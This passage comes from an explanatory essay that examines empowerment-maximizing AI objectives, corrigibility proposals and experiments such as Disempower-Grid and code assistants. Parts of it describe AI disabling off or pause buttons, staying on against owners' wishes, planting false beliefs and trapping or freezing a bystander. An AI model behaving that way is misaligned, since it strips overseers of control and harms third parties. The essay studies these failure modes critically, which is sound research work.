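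When Zhao presses the same point, Cannell goes further and calls the AI's opposition to suicide a success. He is fairly confident that an AI would also prevent suicide if it were guided by coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. His main example is Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray causes a small brain tumour. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure if one existed. Cannell also argues that greater foresight makes people value the distant future more, and that most people don't want others to kill themselves. He thinks even a weak preference against other people's suicide would prevail when an AI combined everyone's wishes.

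Another commenter objects that euthanasia is legal in several countries and widely accepted there, and considers it the right choice in some situations.

Bob's case is a strong argument for treatment and protection when an illness or injury produces the wish to die. It doesn't settle what to do about JenniferRM's person, who has no injury and has had centuries to think, or about a dying patient whose pain nobody can relieve. Empowerment can't distinguish between these people because it gives death the same score in every case. CEV might, though nobody has worked out what it would imply for each of them. The argument from majority preference is also worrying, since it would let many people's mild wishes override one person's deepest wish about their own life.

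Even where CEV and empowerment lead to the same outcome, they do so for different reasons. In Cannell's account, CEV keeps Bob alive by ending his suffering. The empowerment formula has no term for suffering, so an AI that followed it would relieve Bob's pain only as far as the pain limited what he could do. Zhao warns of a person who wants to die, can't, and feels steadily worse.

### Power that nobody can aim

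Another objection is that a person could have enormous power and no way to direct it. One commenter imagines an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts whatever the person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment is as high as possible because different actions lead to different universes, but they have no idea which action leads to which universe.

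Ten unlabelled buttons that each produce a different outcome give a person $\log_2 10$, or 3.32, bits of empowerment. Four labelled buttons that produce four of those outcomes give only 2 bits, so an AI that maximized empowerment would choose the unlabelled buttons. But if the person wants one of the ten outcomes, each equally likely, a single press will get it 40 percent of the time with the labelled buttons and 10 percent of the time with the unlabelled ones.

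The caveat in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* about what a person could feasibly work out seems to help, since it excludes the cryptocurrency fortune. But it doesn't exclude the box if it only concerns which futures the person could plausibly reach. The person can easily press any button, and each press leads to some outcome, but it is hard to reach the outcome they intend.

A stricter rule would measure how much information the outcome carries about the person's intention, instead of their action. Someone facing unlabelled buttons picks one at random regardless of what they want, so their empowerment would be zero bits, while with labelled buttons it would still be 2 bits. This answers the objection in principle, and some later measures similarly count only usable power. But the rule requires the AI to know what people understand about their own situation.

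The same commenter also points out that people often prefer to have less power, even when they could use it well, which the stricter rule does not address. They may want others to have some, fear that it would corrupt them, or not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typing error.

### Letting people correct the AI

In several of these cases, it would help if the AI asked first and stopped when the person objected. JenniferRM proposes roughly this kind of AI, which would offer to help people empower themselves and do nothing to them without permission. The wider property is usually called corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let its overseers correct, change or switch it off.

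Cannell considers corrigibility useful only if the AI starts with the wrong goal, so it would be unnecessary if human empowerment is the right one. But he allows that corrigibility might be useful for a design that combines empowerment with learned human values. His replies on hoarding and friendship both depend on such a design, so by his own reasoning there is a case for making the AI corrigible.

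Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that an AI that simply maximizes people's power could be dangerous because its goal includes giving them the power to switch it off. It might conclude that it can empower them more by staying on for now. It could then turn its owner into a superintelligence, whether or not the owner wanted this, and put the galaxy under the owner's rule before handing over the off switch. The less the owner desired power, the worse this would be. Harms also fears losing a personal love of lazy Sunday afternoons. With vastly more power, Harms could restore that love but might no longer want to.

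In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose a narrower goal. The AI's only aim would be to empower its principals, the people it answers to, to guide, correct and control it. It would explain its reasoning, and seek advice before doing anything irreversible. Asked to maximize a company's profits, it would first ask over what period and by what methods, and make sure the principal could still cancel the task. It would protect itself only because the principal might need it as a tool, and if ordered to shut down, it would do so immediately and without resistance.

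This narrower goal deals with hoarding and manipulation more directly than Cannell's replies do. If a person tells such an AI to spend the coins, it spends them, perhaps after a warning, and an AI that secretly reshaped its principal's wishes would be undermining the control it exists to protect. The goal also has drawbacks. Harms admits that such an AI might follow its owner around the house to make sure of being corrected, until the owner told it to stop, and that it would kill a burglar if its owner insisted. Potham and Harms set out a programme for training and testing corrigible models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but they report no results, so we don't yet know whether training can produce this goal and no other. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI took a broader approach to its public description of how its models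 should behave. It made human agency one of five values and faithfulness to human intent the foundation of those values.

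## Whose empowerment counts, and what tests with AI assistants show

Cannell cites an early test by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), described in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They gave one software agent, the leader, a goal. They trained a second agent, which wasn't told the goal, to maximize the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of steps.

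In one small grid, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the assistant only had to keep clear. With a horizon of 12 steps and a discount factor of 0.7, the assistant held the door open in the first grid and stayed out of the way in the second. With a short horizon and the same discount factor, it blocked the entrance to the corridor, because a dead end offers few next moves. The researchers also tested the measure that Du and colleagues used in their lander study, but it did not produce both kinds of help at any of the three horizons they tried.

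With a horizon of twelve steps, the leader could reach every cell in the grid even from inside the corridor, so the assistant had no reason to keep the leader out. This fix may not carry over to real life, where no horizon covers everything.

Counting reachable states is impractical in larger worlds, so for a game of tag the team instead measured how evenly the leader spread its next move over the available actions. This score is high when the leader has several escape routes and low when pursuers have it cornered. Without helpers, three pursuers caught the leader an average of 7.55 times per round. Adding three helpers that received the leader's own reward lowered the average only slightly, to 6.94, while three that maximized the leader's choice score lowered it to 2.87. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the first kind of helper learned too little because it got a strong signal only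 when a pursuer caught the leader, whereas the choice score changed at every step.

That result is impressive, but the score did contain information about the leader's goal. The researchers calculated it from the leader's policy, the rule by which it picks its moves, and they had trained that policy on the goal. The score could also mislead a helper, because a leader with no idea where to run would spread its moves just as evenly.

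### Measuring what people actually do

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a measure that would work over many steps and with images as input. They dropped the maximum from the original formula. Their "effective empowerment" is the information that a person's actions carry into the future given how that person and the assistant actually behave:

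$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the assistant, $a_t^H$ is the human's action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the current state, $s^+$ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Someone who never touches a working light switch has one bit of empowerment from it but no effective empowerment. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment therefore gains nothing by adding options that a person ignores. But a contented person who does the same thing every day also has no effective empowerment, even if they are free to do something else, so the assistant may have a reason to disturb their habits.

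To estimate the score, the team trained neural networks to distinguish states that followed a given situation from states that followed other situations. One network received the human's action as input and another did not. If knowing the action made the later state much easier to identify, the action had a large influence, and the assistant got a large reward.

They tested the assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. A program trained by imitation played the human. Higher scores are better:

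| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the human's reward | Du and colleagues' measure | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Neither of the other two methods clearly beat an assistant that acted at random, so the gains of 21 to 40 percent over the random assistant are better evidence than the comparison with those methods. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

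Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward for the human. The guarantee applies to the average over all possible reward functions and assumes that every state is equally likely to be what the human wants. As with the theorems on power-seeking, a particular person with a particular goal may therefore still lose out. The researchers don't want an assistant to hinder, for example, a couple who decide to have a child, even though the couple will then have far fewer choices of holiday.

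### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a person types. Such assistants often start well but keep writing past the point where the programmer wanted something else, so the team trained theirs to stop after the predictable part.

The researchers took a finished program, cut it at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that came next. The assistant then learned to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4. Their running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

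The rule relates to empowerment because predictable text carries little information about the future, so a person loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. This approximation is rough, since a predictable choice can still matter a great deal, for instance when a programmer needs something other than the usual default. The rule also never calculates what the person will be able to do later.

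In the main test with people, 18 participants worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
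|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant. Participants also rated the trained assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61 percent of the time, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The lay summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, written for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them the interesting work. They may just like fewer and shorter interruptions, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

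The team also ran 554 programming problems with a language model, Gemma, standing in for the programmer. The new training raised the success rate by 192 percent on average over an assistant trained in a more standard way. But Gemma had also written the solutions in the training data, so the assistant had practised on Gemma's style. The paper says the method needs only human-written text and no human feedback, but these experiments used text from a model, and the team chose the threshold for the main user study partly because people in a pilot had tended to prefer it. Ellis and colleagues have shown that an assistant can learn when to stop, which is useful, but 15 minutes of coding is little evidence about a person's long-term power.

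### Adding people together

All these assistants served one person. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell leaves open whether the AI would empower a single human, a group or humanity as a whole. He thinks agency comes in degrees and exists at different levels, since the two halves of a brain normally act as one agent and a company is also an agent of a kind. He has also suggested empowering anything the AI recognizes as an agent, perhaps weighting each agent by the evidence for its agency, or treating humanity as one coordinated agent. In November 2023, he conceded that combining many people's interests was still an issue.

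These answers would lead to very different behaviour. If companies count as agents, the people who run them in effect count more than once. An AI that serves one person may have no reason to avoid harming anyone else. Myers and colleagues warn developers to consider historical inequalities of power when they choose whom to empower. They also point out that reversing the sign in their method would produce an AI that minimizes someone's empowerment, such as a political opponent's.

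Even when everyone agrees whose empowerment counts, someone has to decide how to combine it. Suppose two people each have 3 bits of empowerment, or eight options, and an AI can raise one to 5 bits, or 32 options, by lowering the other to 1 bit, or two options. The sum is 6 bits either way, so an AI that maximizes the sum has no reason to avoid the change. Treating the pair as one agent doesn't help, because if their choices don't interfere with each other, they can jointly bring about 8 × 8 = 64 outcomes before the change and 32 × 2 = 64 after it. Adding up options instead of bits is worse, because the total rises from 16 to 34 and the AI would favour the change.

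### What happened to the bystander

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested how an assistant affects people it isn't trying to help. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their goal, and they can share the goal square, so they don't have to compete for it. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal.

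In one grid, the user starts in a corner behind a box, and the bystander has to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push the box into the hallway, which gave the user more room and trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without touching the box.

The result was similar when the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and when it had no body and could move any box. In a fourth grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so increasingly often during training. Nobody had rewarded it for harming the bystander, but a motionless person is presumably less likely to get in the user's way.

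The researchers tried four objectives: an estimate of empowerment, Du and colleagues' measure, and two of the measures of choice from Franzmeyer's team. Each objective significantly disempowered the bystander in all four example grids. They then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving its keys and goals. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. The four exceptions all had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block the way with the box.

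The 96 percent figure isn't a general rate of harm to bystanders, because all 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. Yang and colleagues also say that the effect needs a bottleneck, but homes, hospitals and offices have many, such as doors, lifts and a doctor's time.

The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the bystander had lost out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also raised the bystander's reward but significantly reduced the user's (p < 0.001). Maximizing the sum still doesn't rule out a trade like the one from 3 and 3 bits to 5 and 1. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them can do.

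### Counting goals and protecting the weakest

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, co-author of the corrigibility proposal, have designed a measure that does rule out such trades. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets out a first version. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formulas from stated requirements.

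They measure how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals, where a goal is a set of states the person might want. The AI doesn't try to guess the person's actual goal. If $C_h(g)$ is the chance that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ if they pursued it, reduced for delay, then the person's power is

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 (they favour 2), so reliable options count for more. With $\zeta = 2$, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits.

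They then combine everyone's power as

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits each score 2, while two people with 5 bits and 1 bit score 0.91. The AI would therefore refuse the trade. It would refuse even if the first person gained unlimited power, because the total can't reach 1 while the other person has only 1 bit.

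The protection weakens as the number of people who benefit grows. At $\xi = 1$, no gain to one other person can justify taking someone's last bit, but large gains to two others can, if each of them also starts with 1 bit. To protect that last bit against the gains of a million such people, $\xi$ would have to be about 20. So how the formula weighs one person against many depends on $\xi$, which somebody has to choose.

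A further step combines power over time and across uncertain futures. The AI then favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure may leave out something important.

The only experiment, in the 2025 paper, placed a robot and one simulated human in a small grid with a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging, but the experiment couldn't test how the measure treats inequality because it included only one human.

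### How the earlier objections fare

The new measure handles power that people can't direct toward a goal well, as with the encryption box. With an exponent of 2, the 2025 version gives a person −3.32 bits for the ten unlabelled buttons and 2 bits for the four labelled ones. It also accounts for human error. Suppose one option on a menu serves the person's goal, and they are about 20 times as likely to pick it as any other single option. The AI would then offer about 19 options, because with 100 the person would find the right one only 17 percent of the time. These benefits depend on an accurate model of what people understand and how they choose, which the AI still has to learn.

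Hoarding becomes less of a problem, because a person has the power to spend their coins only if the AI will really let them. Heitzig and Potham predict that the AI would sometimes ask for confirmation and then obey. In their example, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and slightly prefers quick results. Asking once raises the person's chance of getting what they want, discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again lowers it slightly. But the AI in this example commits in advance to obeying after a set number of confirmations. Without that commitment, it could still gain by delaying an irreversible choice.

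Manipulation is harder to assess. In the 2025 version, the AI treats all goals as equally likely at every moment, so it expects neither gain nor loss from changing what someone cares about, such as by turning a spender into a miser. The researchers also predict that it might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them cooperate less. They suggest penalizing this but haven't tested the penalty.

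The AI would also resist some attempts to stop it. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analysed, it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working. But in one calculation, where its help raised a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it would disable the pause button if it expected the person to press it more than about one time in eleven. The AI would therefore be most likely to disable the button when an overseer had good reason to use it often.

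It would also withhold the means of self-harm unless it believed the person probably wouldn't use them, so JenniferRM's climber, who wants to die, would still have to get past it.

The sealed building with a thousand identical rooms is also still a problem. If being in each room counts as a separate goal, the building scores as highly as before. Somebody has to decide which goals are really different, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen list could distort the result. They suggest avoiding the choice by treating every possible state as a goal, but that would count all thousand rooms.

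The formula also leaves open who belongs on the list of people. One person with 3 bits gives a total of 3, while two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2, so adding a second person lowers the total even if the first loses nothing. An AI with any influence over births or who counts as human would need a separate rule to stop it from keeping the list short. Heitzig and Potham expect such difficulties in very large settings.

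They also describe a compromise between empowering people and learning what they want. The AI would begin by counting all goals equally, then give more weight to those that the person's behaviour suggested they had. Developers could set how quickly it learned and how quickly it forgot.
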